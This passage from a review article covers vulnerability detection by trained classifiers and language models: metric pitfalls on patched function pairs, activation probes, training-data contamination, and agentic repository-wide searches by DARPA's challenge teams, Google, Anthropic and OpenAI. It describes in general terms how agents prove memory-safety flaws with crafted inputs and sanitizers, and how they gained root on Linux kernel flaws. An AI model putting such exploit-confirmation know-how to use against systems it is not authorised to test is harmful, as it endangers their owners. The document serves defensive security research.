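Cleaning the data helped UniXcoder more than adding data did. But BenchVul is probably an easier test than most, because its builders kept only flaws that a reader can recognise within one function. They also had language models write examples for the rarer weakness types. The synthetic training examples came from the same process, so part of the rise to 87.4 may come from UniXcoder having learned their style. The benefit also depended on the model. CodeBERT trained on TitanVul scored 50.4 per cent, no better than guessing.

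Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) built VulGate, a balanced dataset of 236,663 functions. In *Data and Context Matter*, they report that their models lose only 4 to 6 per cent on PrimeVul, where others had lost more than 40 points. They attribute the smaller loss to cleaner data and longer inputs. Raising UniXcoder's input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased its F1 on Big-Vul from 88.8 to 94.7 per cent.

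The figure of 4 to 6 per cent compares two different models, one trained and tested on Big-Vul and the other trained on VulGate and tested on PrimeVul. The model trained on VulGate had an F1 of 88.9 per cent on VulGate's own test set and 89.1 per cent on PrimeVul, which suggests that PrimeVul differed little from its training data. PrimeVul is one of VulGate's sources, and although Safdar and colleagues removed overlapping samples, they do not describe withholding whole projects or commits. Their PrimeVul test set also has 7,422 vulnerable functions, more than the 6,968 they list for the entire dataset.

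The gain from longer inputs was measured on Big-Vul, so it does not show that they help on new projects. On recent Linux code, the model found 64 per cent of 78 vulnerable functions with a precision of 94 per cent, far better than any result on VentiVul. But these flaws date from 2024 and 2025, and VulGate's data runs to May 2025, so the test does not require the model to predict later vulnerabilities from earlier ones.

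Ievtushenko and colleagues trained on combined pairs from PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate, and cut each long function around its repair to remove the length problem. CodeBERT still scored 51.7 per cent on new projects. For CodeBERT, cleaner data did not make up for the lack of training on a project's own code, though it may help a stronger model more.

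## Sixty-eight language models judged on patched pairs (2026)

Researchers had to train CodeBERT and most of the other detectors described so far on labelled functions. A general-purpose language model doesn't need this training, because a user can show it a function and ask whether it is vulnerable. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), of the security firm Striga, asked 68 models this question to find out why published scores for similar models differ so widely. They found that F1 depends mostly on how often a model answers "vulnerable".

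The researchers used an API to access seven of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. They ran the other 61, all open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, themselves. All 68 predate the strongest models of December 2026, so the results do not show what the best current models can do.

Every model received the same instructions to decide whether a function contained a memory-safety or security vulnerability, begin its answer with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", and briefly give reasons. Each model judged each version of a function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

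The main test has 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, 423 of them from PrimeVul. For half of the pairs, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program, which is much better evidence than a commit message. The seven API models also judged up to 200 pairs from each of five published benchmarks, including PrimeVul and VulnPatchPairs.

### A model that ignores the code

To interpret the scores, it helps to know what a model would get without reading the code at all. Cichoń and Dmitruk's null model flags any function with the same probability p, whether it is flawed or repaired. Its two verdicts on a pair are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

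```
correct       = p × (1 − p)
reversed      = (1 − p) × p
both flagged  = p × p
both cleared  = (1 − p) × (1 − p)
```

The null model gets as many pairs right as it reverses, whatever the value of p. The researchers therefore subtract one from the other:

```
net score = correct − reversed
```

The null model's net score is always zero, so a score clearly above zero means that a model's verdicts respond to the repair.

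F1 behaves quite differently. With n pairs, the null model flags pn of the flawed functions and pn of the repaired ones, and misses (1 − p)n flawed ones. F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and n cancels out:

```
F1 = 2p / (2p + p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + 2p)
```

| p | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
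| 0.9 | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 |

The null model's F1 rises as it flags more. F1 peaks at 0.67 when the model flags everything, but the model then classifies no pair correctly.

The share of correct pairs can also mislead. Flipping a coin gets more pairs right than 65 of the 68 models did, but has a net score of zero. In the 2024 PrimeVul test, GPT-4 got fewer pairs right than a coin flip would, but had a net score of 4.6 points.

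The net score also equals recall minus the false positive rate, since pairs with both versions flagged add equally to both rates and cancel out. On a set containing only pairs, accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the net score. Unlike F1, accuracy therefore does not reward a model for flagging more functions. The paper's title criticises function-level scores in general, but on paired data the paper's evidence applies only to F1.

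### High F1 with few correct pairs

Across the six test sets, the seven API models classified between 6 and 25 per cent of pairs correctly, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.68. Cichoń and Dmitruk calculated rank correlations over the 42 combinations of model and test set. A correlation of 1 means the combinations rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. Its correlation with the share of correct pairs was 0.16, which could be due to chance.

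The table compares two models on the 1,000 pairs, each with a null model that flags equally often. The figures are in per cent.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Null model, p = 0.884 | 10.3 | 78.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
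| Null model, p = 0.603 | 23.9 | 36.4 | 15.8 | 23.9 | 0 | 54.7 |

GPT-5.2 has a clearly higher F1 score than Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B judged almost twice as many pairs correctly with only 8 billion parameters. Their net scores are practically equal. GPT-5.2 flagged 93 per cent of the flawed functions, but also 84 per cent of the repaired ones.

GPT-5.2 gave the two versions different verdicts less often than Qwen3-8B but was more often right when it did, a difference the net score does not show. It gave different verdicts in only 130 pairs and was right in 111 of these (85 per cent). Qwen3-8B did so in 319 pairs and was right in 207 (65 per cent).

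For 37 of the 68 models, all of them open, the net score was too close to zero to distinguish from the null model's. Another 30 scored clearly above zero, though none by more than 22 points, and one scored clearly below. The best open models, two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.6, did about as well as Grok 4.3, the best API model tested. Special training did not help much. Seven models adapted for security work had net scores between −3 and +4 points.

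Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether their choices had affected the results. They used three other language models to classify each answer's conclusion, instead of relying on the verdict line. This typically changed a model's share of correct pairs by 0.1 points, but by more than 10 for a few models. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens added about two points on 90 pairs, which could be due to chance.

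However, they did not vary the prompt, which may matter more. Opus 4.8 classified 9 per cent of their PrimeVul pairs correctly, whereas *Graph Is the Verifier* reported 27.3 per cent for the slightly older Opus 4.7, also working from single functions. The two studies used different samples and instructions, but a sample of 200 pairs has a margin of error of about five points, so sampling error alone probably does not explain the 18-point gap.

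### One verdict for both versions

Qwen3-8B flagged both versions in 44.3 per cent of pairs, compared with the 36.4 per cent expected if its two verdicts on each pair were independent. For 64 of the 68 models, the verdicts agreed more often than expected under independence. Three of the other four models flagged practically everything.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text shared by the vulnerable and repaired versions determines the verdict. This is a natural explanation, but "determines" is too strong for the 30 models with a positive net score, whose verdicts sometimes changed after the repair.

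Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found the same tendency in 417 pairs from the Linux kernel, many of which included several functions and the definitions they depend on. They tested eight language models and 15 fine-tuned versions. The best accuracy was 52.1 per cent, equivalent to a net score of about four points.

They also measured each model's bias toward flagging or clearing code by subtracting the share of repaired samples it cleared from the share of flawed samples it flagged. The results ranged from −85.5 points, for a model that cleared nearly everything, to +94.8, for one that flagged nearly everything. Fine-tuning on datasets such as Devign and PrimeVul changed how often a model flagged code but did not make it better at telling flawed code from repaired code.

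### Counting only the detections

A model's flag rate matters even more when a study tests the model only on vulnerable code. In *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026) compared 11 models on Android apps, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and software for internet-connected devices, and concluded that no single model was consistently the best.

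The study ran only Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 on all four of its tests. It ran the other nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on just 100 Android samples. Code Llama detected the most (81), followed by GPT-4 (67), but GPT-4 proposed far more valid repairs.

The study's main tables report the share of vulnerable samples that each model detected, but not the false positive rate. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100 per cent on every test and beat all 11 models. Llama 3.3 flagged 94.9 per cent of the 66,699 vulnerable samples from connected devices but named the right type of weakness for only 17.4 per cent. It may have detected flaws without identifying their type, or it may flag almost any code. Testing it on the more than 480,000 harmless functions in the same dataset could have shown which.

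Kouliaridis and colleagues also gave Code Llama a database to search, which raised its detection of vulnerable software libraries from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. But the database contained the CVE records for the libraries in the test, so the model could look up the answers.

### Reading the models' activations

A low net score could mean that the function's text does not reveal which version is flawed, or that the model fails to use what the text reveals. To find out which, Cichoń and Dmitruk examined the models' activations, the vectors that each layer calculates for the tokens. They averaged these into one vector h per function and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that leaves the language model itself unchanged:

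```
score = w · h + b
```

The researchers fitted w and b on labelled functions, then tested the probe on projects left out of training. A pair counts as correct if the flawed version gets the higher score, so random guessing is right half the time.

The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. The word-frequency method is a trained bag-of-words classifier that gives more weight to rare tokens. The second figure for choosing the shorter version was calculated from the published counts.

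| Method | All 1,000 pairs | 564 pairs of similar length | 125 pairs where the repair shortened the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 67 models | 76–83 | 78 (median) | 55 (median) |
| Word frequencies | 73 | 64 | 45 |
| Choosing the shorter version | 88 | at least 78 | 0 |
| The model's own verdict, six models | 50–57 | | |

The results on all 1,000 pairs are not very informative, because choosing the shorter version beats every probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore emphasise the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5 per cent. The probe was right on 78 per cent of these, 14 percentage points more than word frequencies achieved.

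But using those pairs does not entirely remove the effect of length. The flawed version is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 were among the 564 pairs, the repaired version would be longer in the other 439, or 78 per cent. The paper gives 50 per cent for length on these pairs, which does not fit its counts. A repair that adds one line to a 100-line function barely changes the length but still adds code the probe can detect, such as an `if` followed by a `return`.

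The 125 pairs in the last column support this explanation. When the repair shortened the code, the probe did little better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add. Such code can be real evidence of safety, as in `greet`, but recognising it is a much narrower skill than recognising vulnerabilities.

The function's text therefore contains some information about which version is the repaired one. This is consistent with the finding by Risse and colleagues that most functions cannot be judged without their callers or the functions they call, because a probe can detect an added check without determining whether an attacker could have exploited its absence.

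The probe also had two advantages over the models' own verdicts. It learned from labelled examples, while the models received only a prompt, and it only had to rank two versions, while the models had to give an absolute verdict on each. The second advantage matters a great deal, as three invented pairs of scores show:

| Function | Flawed version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| `greet` | 2.3 | 2.1 |
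| A long function | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| A very short function | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The probe ranks all three pairs correctly. But it classifies a pair correctly only if the alarm threshold lies between the pair's two scores, and no single threshold lies between the scores of more than one pair.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, measured this difference in eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations of repaired C functions from those of flawed ones to get a direction in activation space. In 87 to 88 per cent of held-out test pairs, the flawed version lay further along this direction. But a probe that classified functions one at a time had an AUC of at most about 0.65, and a small neural network did no better.

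Melo and colleagues warn that the direction may partly reflect how code generally changes over time. Testing this would require pairs of code samples from before and after ordinary cleanup. The only such dataset they mention is for C++ and has 16 examples.

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on four types of weakness and tested them on 147 real Python vulnerabilities of other types. Across five models, the probes ranked the vulnerable and patched versions correctly in 61 to 67 per cent of pairs, so part of the signal carries over to new types of flaw. The same models gave both versions the same written verdict in 72 to 97 per cent of cases. In preliminary tests on weakness types found mainly in C and C++, however, the probes did no better than chance.

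None of these experiments shows that a language model uses the information when it writes its verdict. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the verdict changes, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do.

### Contamination from pre-training

Developers train language models on public text, which may include a benchmark's functions, their repairs and the CVE records that describe them. This form of leakage, called contamination, is rarely possible for outsiders to check because most developers do not publish their training data. Cichoń and Dmitruk could not rule it out, since most of their test data was public before any of the 68 models appeared. But contamination would normally raise scores, so it is unlikely to explain why the models scored so low.

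One way to avoid the problem is to use code that has never been public. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program with 1.7 million lines of code. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Teamscale.

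Each model received the complete files that the repair had changed and had to name the methods (Java's term for functions) that needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one method the developers had changed. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model | Precision, open source | Precision, Teamscale | F1, open source | F1, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 45 | 71 | 51 |
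| o3-mini | 62 | 36 | 65 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 | 22 | 57 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 | 26 | 51 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65 | 43 | 51 | 32 |

Average precision fell from 56 to 34 per cent, and F1 fell by about 20 points. The fall in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini.

The different mixtures of flaws in the two sets do not explain the fall, because F1 also dropped when flaws of the same type were compared. The average drop was 27 points for access-control flaws and about 16 for injection flaws. GPT-4o was an exception, doing slightly better on Teamscale's injection flaws, but there were only ten of them.

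A more serious problem is that all the closed code comes from one product, whose flaws may be harder to find. The models may also know the libraries and habits of popular open-source projects without having memorised any particular vulnerability, in which case distribution shift would explain the fall. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier, and present their work as a case study.

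They also split the open-source flaws by date, with 81 CVE records from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. All five models had lower F1 on the newer flaws, but the difference was significant only for o3-mini. This split is a weak test of contamination because the models could have seen many of the newer records in training too. The training data ran until at least October 2023, and all but one of the 19 newer records date from 2023.

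Researchers can also contaminate models on purpose to measure the effect. In *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark for the programming language Rust, three open models improved at detection after training on the test set. Rewriting the code without removing the flaws lowered the inflated F1 for locating the flawed lines by up to 71.2 points. But the contaminated Qwen models remained very accurate at deciding whether code was vulnerable, so rewriting a benchmark does not necessarily undo the effect of contamination.

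Zibaeirad and Vieira found no measurable benefit from contamination on the Linux pairs. They compared 314 pairs from before 2025 with 103 from 2025, and checked which of the vulnerabilities also appeared in the datasets used for fine-tuning. In 84 per cent of the overlapping cases, the dataset contained nothing useful to memorise, for example because it listed the CVE but lacked the vulnerable function. The best accuracy was also only two points above chance, so there was little sign that the models had memorised answers.

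High scores do not always come from contamination. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tests language-model agents that check whether a static analyser's warnings are real. When three models received only the names of test cases from a public benchmark, they labelled 50 to 52 per cent correctly, so they had not memorised the label for each name. An agent reached an F1 of 95.5 per cent on vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ projects that dated from 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised those versions, although its training data may well have included older code from the same projects.

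## Language models that search whole projects and run the code (2025 and 2026)

The 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested had to judge a function from its text and could not check their answers. The systems that found thousands of new vulnerabilities in 2026 instead give a language model all the files in a project's repository, along with tools for searching, compiling and running the code. The model looks for flaws anywhere in the project, without having to label every function, and tries to prove each flaw with an input that makes the program misbehave.

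### From a suspicion to a crash

Suppose `greet` belongs to a program that reads the user's name from a settings file. The model flags `strcpy` because it copies text without a length limit, then searches the project for every call to `greet`. If all the callers reject names longer than 19 letters, the model rules out the bug. If any caller passes the name on unchecked, the model writes a short script that produces a settings file with a very long name, then runs the program on that file.

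A small overflow might go unnoticed in an ordinary run. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds code that stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside the memory it may use. The sanitizer then reports the line with `strcpy`. If the program doesn't crash, the model can read the output, correct its script and try again. After a repair, the same input should no longer cause a crash, and the project's tests should still pass.

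*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines seven systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Five of the systems collect suspected vulnerabilities using language models, static analysers and lists of risky functions, then discard the unlikely ones. Four of these try to prove that the rest are real, while the fifth, Lacrosse, writes repairs without trying to prove them first. All seven systems also use fuzzing, and in six of them language models write starting inputs for the fuzzer. In five, the fuzzer also receives inputs that a model wrote to cause a crash but that failed, since a small random change may make one work.

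### Which errors a test run removes

In principle, a model with access to the repository can open a function's callers and read the context that Risse and colleagues found missing from single functions, though it still has to work out which code is relevant.

Running the program is also a way to check the verdict, which matters most when flaws are rare. The detector in the background section raised 585 alarms on 10,000 functions, and only 90 were real. Suppose a test run confirms 70 of those 90 and, by mistake, 5 of the 495 false alarms. The developer now reads 75 reports, 93 per cent of which are real, but recall falls from 90 to 70 per cent.

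Running the code also makes patched pairs easier to tell apart. A long name crashes the original `greet` but not the repaired one, however similar the two texts are. This is why executable evidence is the best-checked kind in the audit by Nong and colleagues, where 23 of 24 such datasets had independently checked labels. Such evidence is hard to produce, though, and the audit cites a benchmark whose builders started from 448 CVE records and ended up with 23 working demonstrations.

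Detectors that run the code can still miss flaws and raise false alarms. A failed attempt to crash a program doesn't show that the code is safe. Many flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, never cause a crash and need their own tests. A test program may also produce a false alarm by calling a function in a way that the real program never does.

Contamination of the training data can inflate a benchmark score, but a crash in the current version of a program is real regardless of what the model was trained on. Training data may still influence where the model looks, since flaws that resemble published ones are probably easier for it to find than new kinds.

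### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The final of DARPA's competition, in August 2025, is the most informative test of such systems because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. Most were modelled on old flaws but newly made by hand, to prevent the language models from recalling the answers. The scored part used 24 open-source projects in C and Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. Seven systems searched them for about 143 hours without human help.

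Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figure was 37 per cent. The systems repaired 43 of the 63 (68 per cent). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the project's maintainers discovered at about the same time.

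The 86 per cent is the combined result of seven teams, so it overstates what a single system would find. It also applies only to planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Nobody knows how many natural flaws the systems missed.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but that counts every successful submission as a task, including repairs and assessments of static-analyser warnings. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, although the seven teams often paid to find the same flaw.

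Teams had to submit an input that triggered each flaw they claimed. For most systems, more than 80 per cent of these submissions were correct. Only 61.8 per cent of Theori's were correct, and the resulting penalty dropped the team from second place to third.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams' scores to how stable their systems were, so the scores are a limited measure of the language models' quality. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably brought down two of the leading systems. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It earned 70.1 points for proving flaws, second only to the winner, Team Atlanta, with 79.6. This shows that a system based mainly on fuzzing can prove many flaws, but not that fuzzing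 beats language models, because other systems had stalled.

### Google's Big Sleep and the search of Chrome

Big Sleep is an agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In July 2025 it helped identify a critical flaw in the database SQLite. Google Cloud says only attackers knew about the flaw, and they were about to use it. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of their preparations but could not find the cause. Techzine reports that years of fuzzing and manual review had missed the flaw.

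That summer, Google published its first list of Big Sleep's findings, 20 flaws in open-source software. A company spokesperson told Dataconomy (2025) that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert checked each one before Google reported it.

In early 2026, the security team for Google's Chrome browser built a system around the language model Gemini. One of its first discoveries was a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. The team gave the models Chrome's full history and its past CVE records. A second agent criticises the findings, using developers' notes on which parts of the program trust each other.

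Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The total includes fixes for flaws reported by outsiders, who sent more reports in the first months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so it does not measure the AI system's performance alone. But a fix is better evidence of a real flaw than a model's own verdict, because the people responsible for the code accepted the problem and changed the program. Google adds that fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

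### Anthropic's findings, from candidate to repair

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 partners, who used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

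Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. It sends some of its findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. The table gives Anthropic's counts as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by these firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
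| Known to be repaired | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2 per cent of the reviewed findings to be valid. Pinzger and colleagues estimated that about 5 per cent of the alarms from their function-level system would be correct in a typical project. The two figures measure different things, but a gap this large suggests that searching a project and reproducing the flaws solves much of the false-alarm problem.

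The 94.2 per cent may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic puts the most serious findings first and the reviewed ones are therefore not a random sample. "Valid" also includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is normally unreachable. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way.

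The models also tend to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real but only 62.4 per cent to be high or critical.

Only about one in eight of the reported flaws has a known fix, but the other reports may still be correct. Anthropic describes checking, reporting and fixing flaws as the bottleneck, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

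### OpenAI and the Linux kernel

OpenAI released its agent Codex Security in March 2026. The agent first writes a description of what a project does and what it trusts, then searches for flaws and, where possible, tests them in an isolated copy of the program. In 30 days it scanned 1.2 million commits and, by its own count, reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI says false positives fell by more than half during testing but does not give the rate before or after. The 14 CVE records for flaws in widely used open-source projects are a firmer measure of the agent's results.

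Later in the year, OpenAI produced much stronger evidence by searching the Linux kernel for flaws that, like the Sudo overflow in the background section, give an ordinary user full control of the computer. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from 4 November 2026, reports 948 such vulnerabilities from a single run, each with a proposed repair. "Scout" and "analyst" agents searched for the flaws, and later stages validated the findings and assessed whether an attacker could use them.

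OpenAI's system identified 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and gained administrator access in tests with 948 of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The system itself confirmed these 948, not the kernel's maintainers, but gaining control of a test machine is strong evidence that a flaw is real. The other 776 may include real flaws that are less useful to an attacker.

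The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). A third of the flaws were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*), so about 630 were not.

### Three models, 121 issues, one in common

None of these company figures shows what share of the flaws the systems missed, but a comparison that the security vendor Echo published in November 2026 gives a rough idea. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same three open-source projects, two in Java and one in JavaScript. All three models used the same search system and validation process.

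The three models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, unreachable code and behaviour that the projects document as intended, which left 121 possible issues. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that 100 of these were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

Low overlap suggests that many flaws remain unseen. If the models had found nearly everything, they would mostly have found the same things. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animal twice. Assume that the projects contain N issues, and that each model finds each issue with the same probability p, independently of the other models. Then

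```
found by exactly one model:     3 × N × p × (1 − p)²  =  100
found by exactly two models:    3 × N × p² × (1 − p)  =   20
```

Dividing the second line by the first gives p / (1 − p) = 0.2, so p is 1/6 and N is 288. Each model would have found about a sixth of the issues, and all three together would have missed about 167. Under the same assumptions, all three models would have found 1.3 issues in common, close to the actual count of one.

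The good fit does not make the estimate reliable, because the assumptions are doubtful. Some flaws are surely easier to find than others, so the easy ones make up most of the overlap and the true total is higher than 288. But if each model specialises in different kinds of flaw, overlap will be low even when few flaws remain to be found. In the extreme case, the 121 issues could be all there are.

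False alarms would inflate the estimate, since different models are unlikely to make the same mistake. If 20 of the 100 issues found by a single model are not real, the same calculation gives a total of 208, with about 107 missed. Echo sent 55 findings rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. Two runs of the same model would also overlap only partly, because its results vary by chance. Google runs its models over Chrome several times for this reason.

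Only a known total, like the 63 planted flaws in DARPA's final, would turn these counts into a measured recall.

Findings seem to overlap more in code that many people search. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, said that roughly 30 per cent of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, two security companies, one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, independently found the same critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a language used to run websites. These cases don't contradict Echo's result, because when hundreds of people search the same code, many reports will coincide even if each search finds only a small share of the flaws.

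The searches varied more in price than in usefulness. A search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two missed. GLM-5.3 was the least reliable at assessing what an attacker could really use. A team with a limited budget may do better with several cheap searches than with one expensive one, if it has time to check the results.

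### Checking the repairs

The same systems usually propose a repair. Wheeler's 2026 OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, advises developers not to assume that such repairs are correct. They may cover only one special case, introduce another vulnerability or break something that worked. For example, a change to `greet` that rejects names of more than 20 letters stops the crash with a 200-letter name but still lets a 20-letter name overflow the array by one character.

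The guide cites a study by the software company 1Password in which language models fully repaired complex vulnerabilities, without changing the program's behaviour, only 26.0 per cent of the time. The security firm Trail of Bits objected that some of the prompts had specified the wrong repair or prohibited testing. By its count, 86 per cent of the patches blocked the supplied attack. Both Trail of Bits and the guide acknowledge that this figure is too generous, for the same reason as in the `greet` example.

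PatchBench, another 2026 test, falls between the two. Its builders tried to prevent models from recalling published repairs, and checked that each patch removed the flaw itself and left the program working. The best agent solved 59 per cent of the 213 tasks, and 67 were not solved by any agent. Wheeler concludes that developers should verify every fix, especially when the flaw is complex.

### Is there still a use for small trained classifiers?

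Small classifiers are fast. In 2018, VulDeePecker took 156 seconds to classify 12,894 gadgets, not counting the time to extract them. In a very large project, such a model could in principle rank the functions so that an expensive language model checks the most suspicious ones first.

There is little evidence that this would help. Zhang and colleagues describe language models, static analysers and lists of risky functions being used in this role in the AI Cyber Challenge, but not classifiers trained on labelled functions. Theori filtered differently, using the probability that a language model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence, which takes very few extra tokens.

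A filter is also risky, because the later stages never examine what it discards. At the strict false-alarm limit that Ding and colleagues used on PrimeVul, CodeBERT would have discarded almost nine in ten vulnerable functions. Ranking avoids the hard cut-off, but sorting PrimeVul's functions by length worked nearly as well as CodeBERT and needs no model. A classifier can also save less money now that a complete search by a language model can cost $22. The savings would be larger for searching code on the scale of the Linux kernel, or for checking every change to a busy project, if a classifier could be shown to keep most of the real flaws.
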